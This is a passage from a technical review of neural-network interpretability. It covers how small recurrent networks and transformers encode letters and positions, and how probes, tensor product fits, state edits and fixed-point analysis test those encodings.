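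Zhang and McCoy conclude that linear probes can't fully recover the strings from these networks. The first row of the table is a reason for some caution, because the constructed probe for the LSTM beats the trained one by almost ten points, although both are linear. The trained probe may not have been the best linear probe available. Or it may have received only the hidden state, whereas the formula for the LSTM covers the hidden state and the memory cell together.

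### Shared letter vectors or separate pairs

All six constructed probes use the same letter vectors, and Zhang and McCoy suggest that separately trained probes also draw on a letter code shared by all places. The good fit alone can't establish this. Their formula has 64 numbers for each letter and each role but only about 20 symbols and nine roles, so it could give every combination of symbol and role its own unrelated vector. The formula would then be a lookup table in which "r in third place" has nothing in common with "r in second place".

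The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations of letter and place out of the fit. The researchers excluded any string with A in first place, B in second, or so on up to F in sixth, and did the same for the matching distances from the end. The encoder had trained on all combinations. A lookup table has no basis for predicting the missing combinations, but if the letters share a code across places, the formula can work out the vector for A in first place from A in other places and other letters in first place.

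The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline, in which the formula gets all familiar combinations right and recovers which letters are left over, but puts them in random order. With $n$ missing combinations in a string, it would be right $1/n!$ of the time, which is 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four. On strings with several missing combinations, average accuracy was well above this baseline for every architecture and task except transformers that interleave, though accuracy sometimes varied considerably between networks.

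Finding the shared code sometimes required a regularization penalty. On the strings with two missing combinations that the researchers used to tune the fit, the penalty raised the accuracy of the formula for the copying GRUs from 77% to 98%. For interleaving, it raised accuracy from 70% to 88%, while the formula for the reversing GRUs reached 100% without it. An analyst who fitted the copying GRUs only once, without a penalty, would have underestimated how systematic their code is.

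Even a formula that predicts unseen combinations describes only the final vector. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a feather's structure without explaining how it grows. A GRU has no step that multiplies letter vectors by role vectors, and a good fit doesn't explain how its gates produce a similar result. Rebuilding the network's weights from the fitted roles would be a stricter test.

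The fit doesn't identify the binding operation either. In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues replaced the tensor product with number-by-number multiplication of letter and role vectors. With 60 numbers per vector, this also gave 99% substitution accuracy for reversal. Such alternatives are special cases of the tensor product followed by a linear map, so the general formula will fit an encoder that uses any of them.

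### Tensor product probes

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used the same structure to read a state instead of rebuilding it. They studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. Linear probes on its internal vectors classify each of the 64 squares as empty, occupied by the player whose turn it is, or occupied by the opponent. These probes are 99% accurate but need 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and content. The squares correspond to places in a word, and the three possible contents to letters.

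The tensor product probe first turns the model's vector $h$ into a matrix by a linear map $M$, then scores content $c$ on square $s$:

$$B = M(h), \qquad \text{score}(s, c) = p_s^\top B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the new probe was also 99% accurate, with only 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Redundancy in the linear probes doesn't fully explain the saving, because their accuracy dropped to 85% when Lee and colleagues compressed them to the same number of parameters with an SVD. The linear probes' directions could also be largely recovered from the new probe's weights. This would mean little for a version with 64 numbers per square, which is large enough to copy the linear probes and did so.

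The fitted square vectors reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were adjacent squares on the board. The share was clearly lower in two control probes, which Lee and colleagues trained on random boards and on random codes for real boards. They don't claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and contents.

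For a character encoder, the analogous question is whether the vectors for the third and fourth positions are more alike than those for the first and sixth. Controls are just as necessary, because a good fit doesn't determine the distances between role vectors. If we stretch all the role vectors along one axis and adjust the linear map to compensate, the distances change but every prediction stays the same.

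## Editing the state to see whether the decoder uses it

A decoder may not use information that a probe can easily recover. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one for the letter and one for its place, and the decoder multiplies the second by zero. A probe can find the place every time, but the place has no effect on the output. Replacing the whole state with a fitted vector doesn't reveal this, because the output is the same whether or not the vector has the place right. Researchers can test what the decoder uses by editing one property of the state and leaving the rest alone. They either remove the property and measure how much worse the output gets, or change its value and check whether the output changes as predicted.

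### Removing a property

The removal test comes from *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who applied it to BERT, a transformer that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common class. The unchanged output layer then predicted words from the states with those directions removed.

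Deleting any direction can lower accuracy, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the model the true value of the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

A probe of BERT's last layer recognised the first word of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property harmed word prediction. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test did not cover. When BERT predicted masked words, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

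The results for part of speech are harder to interpret because repeated probing deleted 585 of the state's 768 directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two that change the state less. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of the words correctly.

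| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy without part of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated probes, new study | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the new study, repeated probes did less damage than random deletion, so they provided no evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The gentler methods suggest that it does, but that the effect is much smaller than the original 12.3%.

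Mean projection deletes the directions along which the average states of the classes differ. *LEACE* (2023) explains why this works: a linear classifier can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same average state. The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \bar h).$$

Here $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that separate the class averages, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

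LEACE's guarantee covers only linear reading. In the joint unit from the earlier example, both places have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing, even though every value still reveals the place. Even a single threshold classifies three of the four values correctly, which the theorem allows because it concerns expected loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. If LEACE doesn't hurt performance, a decoder that reads its input non-linearly, as a GRU does, may still be using the property.

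Removing information from a small final state can also remove much of the state itself. Distinguishing 30 letters can take 29 directions, so deleting just the third letter's identity from a 64-number state could remove almost half of it. Deleting position from per-character states is easier, because nine places need at most eight directions. Researchers could delete position from the states of both of Aharoni and Goldberg's encoders, using a balanced sample to find the directions. If the soft-attention decoder uses the gradient in the 2017 plots, it should then start to lose track of its position in words with repeated letters, such as "barbarisch".

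### Replacing one letter with another

Removal can create a state that no string produces, so a wrong output may only mean that the decoder can't handle unfamiliar input. With replacement, we can predict the output more specifically. If we change the r in the state for "hart" to an s, the decoder should write "hast".

In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues made such edits using the vectors from their fitted formulas. To change the third letter from r to s, they subtracted the vector for "r in third place" and added the one for "s in third place". The edit changes every number in the state but should change only one letter in the output. The edits had near-perfect accuracy on GRUs, multilayer perceptrons and bottleneck transformers that copy, reverse or interleave letters.

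They also edited GPT-OSS's vectors to move words within a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they edited the vectors so that "polite" described the economists instead. In 98% of such cases, the model then behaved as if it had read the rearranged sentence. When they edited only the vectors of the words concerned, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often, because the vectors of other words also record the sentence's structure. Moving a letter in per-character states may likewise require editing the states of its neighbours.

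### Three hypotheses about small GRUs

An edit can also test *how* a state stores its letters. Csordás and colleagues did this with their string-repeating GRUs, whose states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers. The same network reads the string and then writes it out, taking each symbol it writes as its next input.

Their first hypothesis was that each place has its own subspace, a set of directions that stores only the symbol in that place. To test this, they combined the states of two strings. For example, "bast" has the second and fourth letters of "hart", and "herd" has the first and third. If the hypothesis is right, copying the subspaces for places 1 and 3 from the state for "herd" into the state for "bast" should make the decoder write "hart".

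The subspaces need not line up with the state's coordinates, so the researchers trained a rotation $R$ and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one place or to none. With $m$ equal to 1 for the coordinates of the chosen places and 0 elsewhere, the edited state is

$$\hat h = R^\top\big(m \odot R\,h_{\text{herd}} + (1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{bast}}\big).$$

Training adjusted only the rotation and the assignment, with the GRU frozen, to bring the decoder's output as close as possible to the predicted string. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the string's length.

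The second hypothesis was that the subspaces store pairs of neighbouring symbols. A decoder that has just written h can find the pair starting with h and write its second letter. Pairs alone aren't enough for "barbarisch", where one r comes before b and another before i, so the network would need another mechanism for repeated letters.

Neither hypothesis explained the smallest networks, so the researchers looked at the update gates. In a GRU with a 1,024-number state, the gates of different coordinates closed abruptly at different places in the string, each freezing its coordinate. With a 64-number state, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

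This led to the third hypothesis, that a symbol's direction in the state represents its identity and its magnitude represents its place. The researchers call this an "onion representation", because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To replace the symbol in place $j$, they add

$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

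They trained a vector $e$ for each symbol, and also trained $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, which determine how the scale of each coordinate changes from position to position. The table gives the share of edits after which the decoder wrote the whole predicted string, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Numbers in the state | One subspace per place | One subspace per pair | Scaling by place |
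|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, the scaling edit reached only 21% on the 64-number networks, so it needs the right change of scale. Storing symbols by scaling suits small networks because it takes only 30 directions, whereas giving each combination of 30 symbols and nine places its own direction takes 270.

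### Three letters in one number

The idea works even with a state that consists of a single number. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and make each place ten times smaller than the one before. The string CAB is then

$$3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.01 = 3.12.$$

Two thresholds, at 1.5 and 2.5, identify the first letter of any three-letter string. No threshold can do this for the second letter, because it alternates between A and B as the value grows. For example, AAB, ABB, BAB and BBB have the values 1.12, 1.22, 2.12 and 2.22.

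We can read the second letter once we subtract the first. Subtracting 3 from 3.12 leaves 0.12, and multiplying by ten gives 1.2, which is A under the same thresholds. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by ten again gives 2, which is B. The GRU's decoder can do something similar because its next input is the C it has just output, which determines what to subtract.

Changing a letter is much easier than reading it. To change the second letter of CAB (3.12) from A to C, we add 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2, which gives 3.32, or CCB. The same addition works whatever the other two letters are.

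The sum is a tensor product representation with the fillers 1, 2 and 3 and the roles 1, 0.1 and 0.01. To unbind the second place, we would need a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 0.1 and 0 when multiplied by 1 or 0.01. No such number exists, because the roles are collinear, meaning that each is a multiple of the others. A formula like this can therefore fit a state exactly and predict the effect of every edit even when linear probes can't read most of the letters.

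This distinction matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which covers some features, from a strong version, which covers all of them, and lists the onion representation among the counterexamples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. In the one-number state, writing a letter is a linear operation but reading most letters isn't, so a successful linear edit doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work.

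The scale doesn't have to shrink by a factor of ten. If each place is $\gamma$ times the size of the previous one, and all letter vectors are equally long, the letters after the first add up to at most

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the first letter's size. This is less than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.5, so the first letter dominates. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with $\gamma = 0.4$ that learned only its letter vectors and its output layer, and all five copies repeated every test string correctly.

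Rounding limits how many letters fit, since with $\gamma = 0.4$ the ninth letter has only 0.07% of the first letter's size. The GRUs still worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many coordinates hold overlapping copies of the same information. This storage also works only for decoders that read the string in order or in reverse, because reading the fifth letter requires removing the first four.

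### Why the probes failed

Csordás and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on the 64-number final states. They also trained GRUs whose decoder receives only padding symbols while writing, so it can't use its own output to remove letters from the state. The table gives the share of strings that each probe and decoder recovered without error.

| Reader of the final state | Original GRU receives its own output | Original GRU receives only padding |
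|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU decoder without its own output | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with its own output | 98% | 100% |
| Probe that subtracts each letter it reads | 97% | 96% |

The original network repeats 97% of strings correctly from states on which both standard probes score low. One wrong letter makes the whole string count as an error, so some letters can be readable even when the score is low. The first letter, for example, may be easy to read, as in the one-number example.

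The encoder in the second column has the same size and task, but letters are much easier to read from its states. This difference supports the idea that what the decoder requires shapes the encoder's states. The subspace search can also work on states this small, so their size alone does not explain the failed edits. With the padding-only decoder, edits to pairs succeeded 95% of the time at 64 numbers, and edits to single places succeeded 100% of the time at 128.

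The scaling edit is less selective, since it also worked on the large networks, where separate subspaces explain the states just as well. This is expected because $s_j$ has its own value for each coordinate. If a large network stores the third letter in ten coordinates that no other letter uses, a scale of 1 for those ten and 0 for the rest would describe this exactly. The formula for $s_j$ can't switch coordinates on and off so abruptly, but it gets close by combining different rates of decay. The 87% at size 64 therefore can't establish onion storage without the other evidence, which is the failure of the subspace edits, the gradually closing gates and the success of the probe that peels off letters.

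### English words and a rotating code

These experiments used random symbols, but the letters and sounds of real words follow regular patterns. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a network from *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025). The network is an LSTM encoder-decoder with 128 units that learned to repeat 30,000 English words, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time.

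They found that phonemes nearer the end of the word changed the encoder's state less, as the onion account predicts. In three untrained encoders, the changes stayed about the same size throughout the word, so the decline is a result of training. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions, but in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

Momeni and colleagues therefore propose a "spiral", in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates from one position to the next. Their edit groups the state's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. They compared this edit with the earlier ones by using each to replace one phoneme in a word.

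| Edit | Real word into made-up word | Made-up word into real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per place | 0% | 10% |
| One subspace per pair | 17% | 23% |
| Scaling | 63% | 90% |
| Scaling and rotation | 72% | 93% |

Whether rotation helps depends on the form of the scaling. Adding rotation to a steadily decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original scaling formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. Extra parameters don't explain the advantage of rotation, since the spiral has fewer than the original formula. An edit with a freely chosen vector for each position reached at most 78% accuracy, so the way the network stores a phoneme probably also depends on the neighbouring phonemes.

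When both words were real, the two scaling edits reached over 99% and the edit with one subspace per place rose to 57%. The decoder has learned these words, so it may produce the right one even when the edited state is slightly wrong. Excluding made-up words with three-phoneme sequences that don't occur in the training words also raised the spiral's accuracy, from 72% to 87%. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the code for position reflects the sound patterns of English, but corrections by the decoder could produce the same effect. Edits that turn real words into unfamiliar strings are therefore a more demanding test.

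The choice of state vector mattered even more than the choice of formula. In a version of the test limited to plausible sound sequences, editing only the memory cell worked 89% of the time, while editing only the hidden state never worked. A researcher who edited only the hidden state might have concluded that the decoder doesn't use the stored phonemes.

Momeni and colleagues describe both the onion and the spiral as compressed tensor product representations that differ only in their role vectors. If a letter's vector doesn't rotate between positions, only its scale distinguishes them, as in the onion. If it rotates by 90 degrees each time, every position has its own direction for that letter, as in separate subspaces. Larger networks might rotate the vector further, which Momeni and colleagues suggest testing because their results come from a single network.

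They also found that responses in the human auditory cortex change less from one phoneme to the next as a spoken word goes on. These recordings are only correlational and include too few repetitions to test for rotation. For transformers, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a vector's magnitude encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

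### When a learned edit misleads

The subspace and scaling edits were trained on the decoder's output, so training may have found a way to steer the decoder that the encoder never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

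Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose we want to make the network output 5 when its input is 1. The hidden states for inputs 1 and 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second state into the first. This adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces the intended output without changing the third unit, which is the only one that normally carries the number to the output. It uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

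Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They trained an edit of one direction in a feed-forward layer to make the model treat the names as if they had appeared in the opposite order. It reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, although replacing the layer's entire activity slightly strengthened that preference. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 14%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that later layers read, passed the same check, with reductions of 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

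In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the feed-forward edit failed to find any relevant structure because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift important because several components can contribute to one answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", since the effect of such an edit is a fact about the network.

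They also argue that the check would reject even the third unit in the toy network, because keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output changes the result of the edit from 5 to 1.8. But the result drops because they leave that part shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the edit gives 5 again. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the toy network is too simple for this check to tell the two apart.

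An edit through a dormant direction shows that the decoder *could* respond to a change that the encoder never makes, but not that the decoder normally uses a stored letter. We can check for this directly in a final state. After editing the state for "hart" to represent "hast", we run the encoder on "hast" and measure how close the edited state is to the real one. If the decoder writes "hast" but the two states are far apart, the edit may have taken a route that the encoder doesn't use.

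Another safeguard is to derive the edit from the encoder's states instead of training it on the decoder's output. Momeni and colleagues did this in part, using each phoneme's average effect on the state as its vector and training only the scaling and rotation. The spiral edit still worked 62% of the time, against 57% for scaling alone. McCoy and colleagues went further and fitted their formulas only to the encoder's states, so the near-perfect accuracy of their edits can't come from training an edit to exploit the decoder.

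The same fitted vectors could help distinguish the three kinds of storage. We can compute the change that turns r into s in third place and the change that does so in fourth place, then measure the angle between them. The two changes should be parallel if only scale marks the place, and perpendicular if each place has its own subspace perpendicular to the others. A rotating code could produce any angle in between.

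## From stored information to the computation

Even if we know that a GRU's final state for "hart" stores four letters with their positions, and that the decoder uses them, we still don't know how the encoder put them there. The update function has to determine each letter's position without receiving a step number, and the formulas that McCoy and colleagues fitted describe only the final state. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, describes the same gap for language models. Researchers have found a lot of structure in the internal vectors but have made little progress on how the weights compute with them.

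### Two rules for adding a letter

Yedetore and Kim, in *Implicit mechanisms for symbol manipulation in RNNs*, a conference poster from 2025, propose one update rule for GRUs that copy strings and another for GRUs that reverse them. Both rules use the tensor product to bind a symbol's vector to the vector of a place. To copy, the network works out the next free place from the old state, binds the new symbol to it and adds the result:

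$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t \otimes S(h_{t-1}), \qquad S(h_{t-1}) = r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the vector for place $t$, and $S$ is the operation that finds it. To reverse, the network moves every stored symbol up by one place and always binds the new one to the first:

$$h_t = P(h_{t-1}) + x_t \otimes r_1, \qquad P(x \otimes r_j) = x \otimes r_{j+1}.$$

For "hart", the two rules fill places 1 to 4 as follows:

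| After reading | Copying rule | Reversing rule |
|---|---|---|
| h | h – – – | h – – – |
| a | h a – – | a h – – |
| r | h a r – | r a h – |
| t | h a r t | t r a h |

Each rule ends up with the letters in the order the decoder has to write them. The reversing rule is linear, since it multiplies the old state by one fixed matrix and the new letter by another, then adds the results. The copying rule has to multiply the new letter by something computed from the old state, which a GRU can do with its gates.

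A two-dimensional plot of the final states may not distinguish the copying rule from the reversing rule. The state for "hart" under the copying rule is the same as the state for "trah" under the reversing rule, so if the sample contains every four-letter string, the two rules produce the same set of points. The plots differ only in which string each point represents, so colouring one by first letter gives the same picture as colouring the other by last letter.

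The two rules can produce the same final state for every word, because the numbering of the places is arbitrary. If new letters enter at place 4 and move down towards place 1, then after four letters h is in place 1, a in 2, r in 3 and t in 4, as under the copying rule. Every plot, probe, fitted formula and edit of the final states would then give the same result for both rules. The final states match only if all strings have the same length, as they did when Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula to copying and reversing networks.

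Plots of the intermediate states can also look similar under the two rules. Under either rule, the state after three letters has three places filled, so its average over many random strings is the average letter in each of those three places. If the place vectors are perpendicular and equally long, both rules give the same distances between the averages at different positions, and the same gradient by position.

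The change in the state at a single step is more informative. The third letter of both "hart" and "herd" is r. Reading it adds the same vector to the state in both words under the copying rule, but under the reversing rule the change also depends on the earlier letters, because they move.

Splitting the states into parts also distinguishes the rules. In the earlier example with nine random letters, which followed the copying rule, the current letter accounted for 2% of the variance by itself and 18% jointly with its place. Under the reversing rule, the current letter always occupies the first place, so it would account for all 20% by itself.

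### Rebuilding a gate from the fitted roles

Yedetore and Kim trained GRUs to copy and to reverse, and fitted tensor product formulas to the state after every symbol instead of only the last one. They compared schemes in which every role has its own unrelated vector with recursive schemes, in which the same matrix turns each role into the next. Counting from the left, for example, the recursive roles are $v$, $Lv$, $L^2v$ and so on. The scheme that fitted best counts from both ends. A symbol with $i$ symbols before it and $j$ after it has the role

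$$L^i\, u\, R^j,$$

where $u$, $L$ and $R$ come from the fit. With this scheme, they report, the formula approximates the states "almost perfectly".

Both update rules are special cases of this scheme. When a new symbol arrives, every old symbol has one more symbol after it, so its role gains a factor of $R$. If $R$ changes nothing, the old symbols keep their roles, as in the copying rule. If $L$ changes nothing, every new symbol enters with the role $u$ and the roles of the old symbols change, as in the reversing rule. A good fit is therefore compatible with either rule or a mixture, and one has to inspect the fitted matrices to tell which. The spiral that Momeni and colleagues found in a word-repeating LSTM is also close to a recursive scheme, with a matrix that shrinks and rotates vectors.

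The more unusual part of the poster is about the weights. A GRU computes its update gate from the new symbol and the old state:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_{iz}x_t + W_{hz}h_{t-1}),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Yedetore and Kim suggest that in a copying GRU, $W_{hz}$ does the work of $S$. It would read from the old state which places are full and set the gate so that the new symbol enters the next one. This would fit the large string-repeating GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, in which the gates of different coordinates closed at different places in the string.

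To test the idea, Yedetore and Kim built a substitute for $W_{hz}$ out of the fitted symbol and role vectors, put it into the trained GRU and ran the network. They report that it "performs well" with the two-sided recursive roles. This is stronger evidence about the computation than a fit to the states, because the substitute has to produce usable gates at every step, and an error at one step carries over to the next.

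The substitute for $W_{hz}$ is still only part of an explanation. The GRU has six such weight matrices, and the other five kept their trained values, so they may account for much of the copying. A useful comparison would be the same GRU with $W_{hz}$ set to zero or shuffled. If it still copied most strings, the substitute's success would be little evidence for the explanation. Yedetore and Kim conclude that the processing depends on these representations "at least sometimes". Yedetore's 2026 CV lists the poster and two talks on related themes, one before it and one after, but no full paper on this work.

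### Finding states that stand still

Testing an update rule in this way requires guessing the rule first. Fixed-point analysis needs no guess about symbols and places. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for states that the network barely changes, and then study how it behaves close to them. For a network that works in steps, with update function $F$, the search minimises

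$$q(h) = \tfrac12 \lVert F(h, 0) - h \rVert^2,$$

starting from many states that the network visits during normal use. If $q$ is zero, $h$ is a fixed point. If it is merely tiny, $h$ is a slow point, which is often just as useful, since few tasks require a network to remember something forever.

Near such a point $h^*$, the update is almost linear:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + B\,x_t.$$

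The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and $B$ contains those with respect to the input. A deviation along an eigenvector of $J$ is multiplied by the eigenvalue $\lambda$ at every step. It fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is close to 1. The time constant $|1/\ln|\lambda||$ expresses the rate of decay or growth in steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory of 1.4 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100.

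A network with a single unit shows the method at work. Let

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Without input, the network has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue is 2 at the middle point, so nearby states move away from it, and 0.17 at the outer two, so nearby states return to them quickly. The network can therefore store one bit. If the state is 0.96 and an input of −1 arrives, the state falls to 0.72 and then returns to 0.96. An input of −3 instead pushes it past 0, the boundary between the two stored values, to −0.80, and it settles at −0.96.

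Sussillo and Barak found a larger version of this in a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three such bits. It had 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from nearly all directions and repel it along one. They increased the strength of an input pulse in small steps to check that the network uses the saddles. With each increase, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it switched to the other memory.

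Another of their networks learned a small version of the reversing rule. Its 100 units received pulses of varying size at random times and had to output the average of the last two. Each new pulse therefore had to take first place and move the previous one to second. They found a two-dimensional surface of slow points, with one dimension for each stored value.

They then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, at each moment using the one from the nearest slow point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the old one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses roughly between −1 and 1, so the linear systems approximated the storing much better than the moving.

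The method could also help tell the two string rules apart. If the input is a vector of zeros, the copying rule adds nothing, so every stored string is a fixed point and every eigenvalue is 1. The reversing rule still moves each letter up by one place until it drops out after the last. Its eigenvalues are all zero, which normally means that the network loses stored information at once, yet with four places a letter lasts for four steps. The analysis therefore also has to check what $J$ does when applied repeatedly. One complication is that real character encoders receive a letter at every step, so a zero input may be unlike anything in their training data.

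### A plot with a mechanism behind it

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used fixed points to explain a projection. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other recurrent designs to judge whether reviews are positive or negative. In the main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. In a plot of these components, the state started near the middle and moved towards one end or the other as the network read the review.

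Smooth paths in such a plot suggest that the network keeps a running score, but drift alone can also produce them. If it does keep a score, its fixed points should form a line, a state on the line should stay put when no input arrives, and positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions along the line. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output weights. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, while the average review was about 175 words long. "Good" words and "bad" words pushed the state in opposite directions along this direction, and neutral words hardly moved it. The other network designs and two other datasets gave similar results.

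The linear description was off by about 10% at each step. These errors accumulated over a review, so the linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem was the approximation rather than linearity itself. A description can therefore identify a network's main mechanism without being accurate enough to replace the network.

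A running score also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a further mechanism because the gated networks scored a few points higher than a model that only counts words. Their results support this mainly for Yelp, where the GRU scored 95.8% and the word-counting model 93.4%. On IMDB film reviews, the word-counting model beat all four networks.

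*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) addressed this gap with an artificial task in which "extremely" affects the next word and "not" affects the next four. A GRU trained on this task again had a line of slow points. It also had directions associated with the two modifiers, along which activity faded faster, so the hidden state could retain for a few steps the information that one of them had occurred.

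Fixed-point analysis is still in use. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalises to more than two classes. With $N$ classes, the stable states form an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which holds a running score for each class. A string-copying network cannot summarise what it must remember so compactly, so it is likely to be harder to analyse.

### How much is a full explanation?

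ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, shows how far even simple cases are from a complete account. One family of these networks reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. The update is about as simple as a recurrent network's can be:

$$h_{t+1} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{hi}x_t),$$

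where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A third matrix turns the final state into one score per position.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights instead of from test examples, which takes more than describing what the units store. The practical test, one of two that ARC applies to such estimates, is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as running the network on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation.

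The stricter test, for full understanding, measures surprise in bits. Every fact about the weights that we have to check for the explanation adds to the total, as does any accuracy the explanation doesn't account for. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which the first and second units end up holding

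$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

For the inputs 3 and 5, the state is (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. A positive first unit means the first number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't quite cancel. From the size of the mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation involved about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation.

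That analysis checks each linear piece of the network's function separately, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network.

The next one has 16 units and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC could read some of the update rules directly from the weights. Two units, numbers 2 and 4, follow approximately

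$$n_2' = \operatorname{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \operatorname{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4).$$

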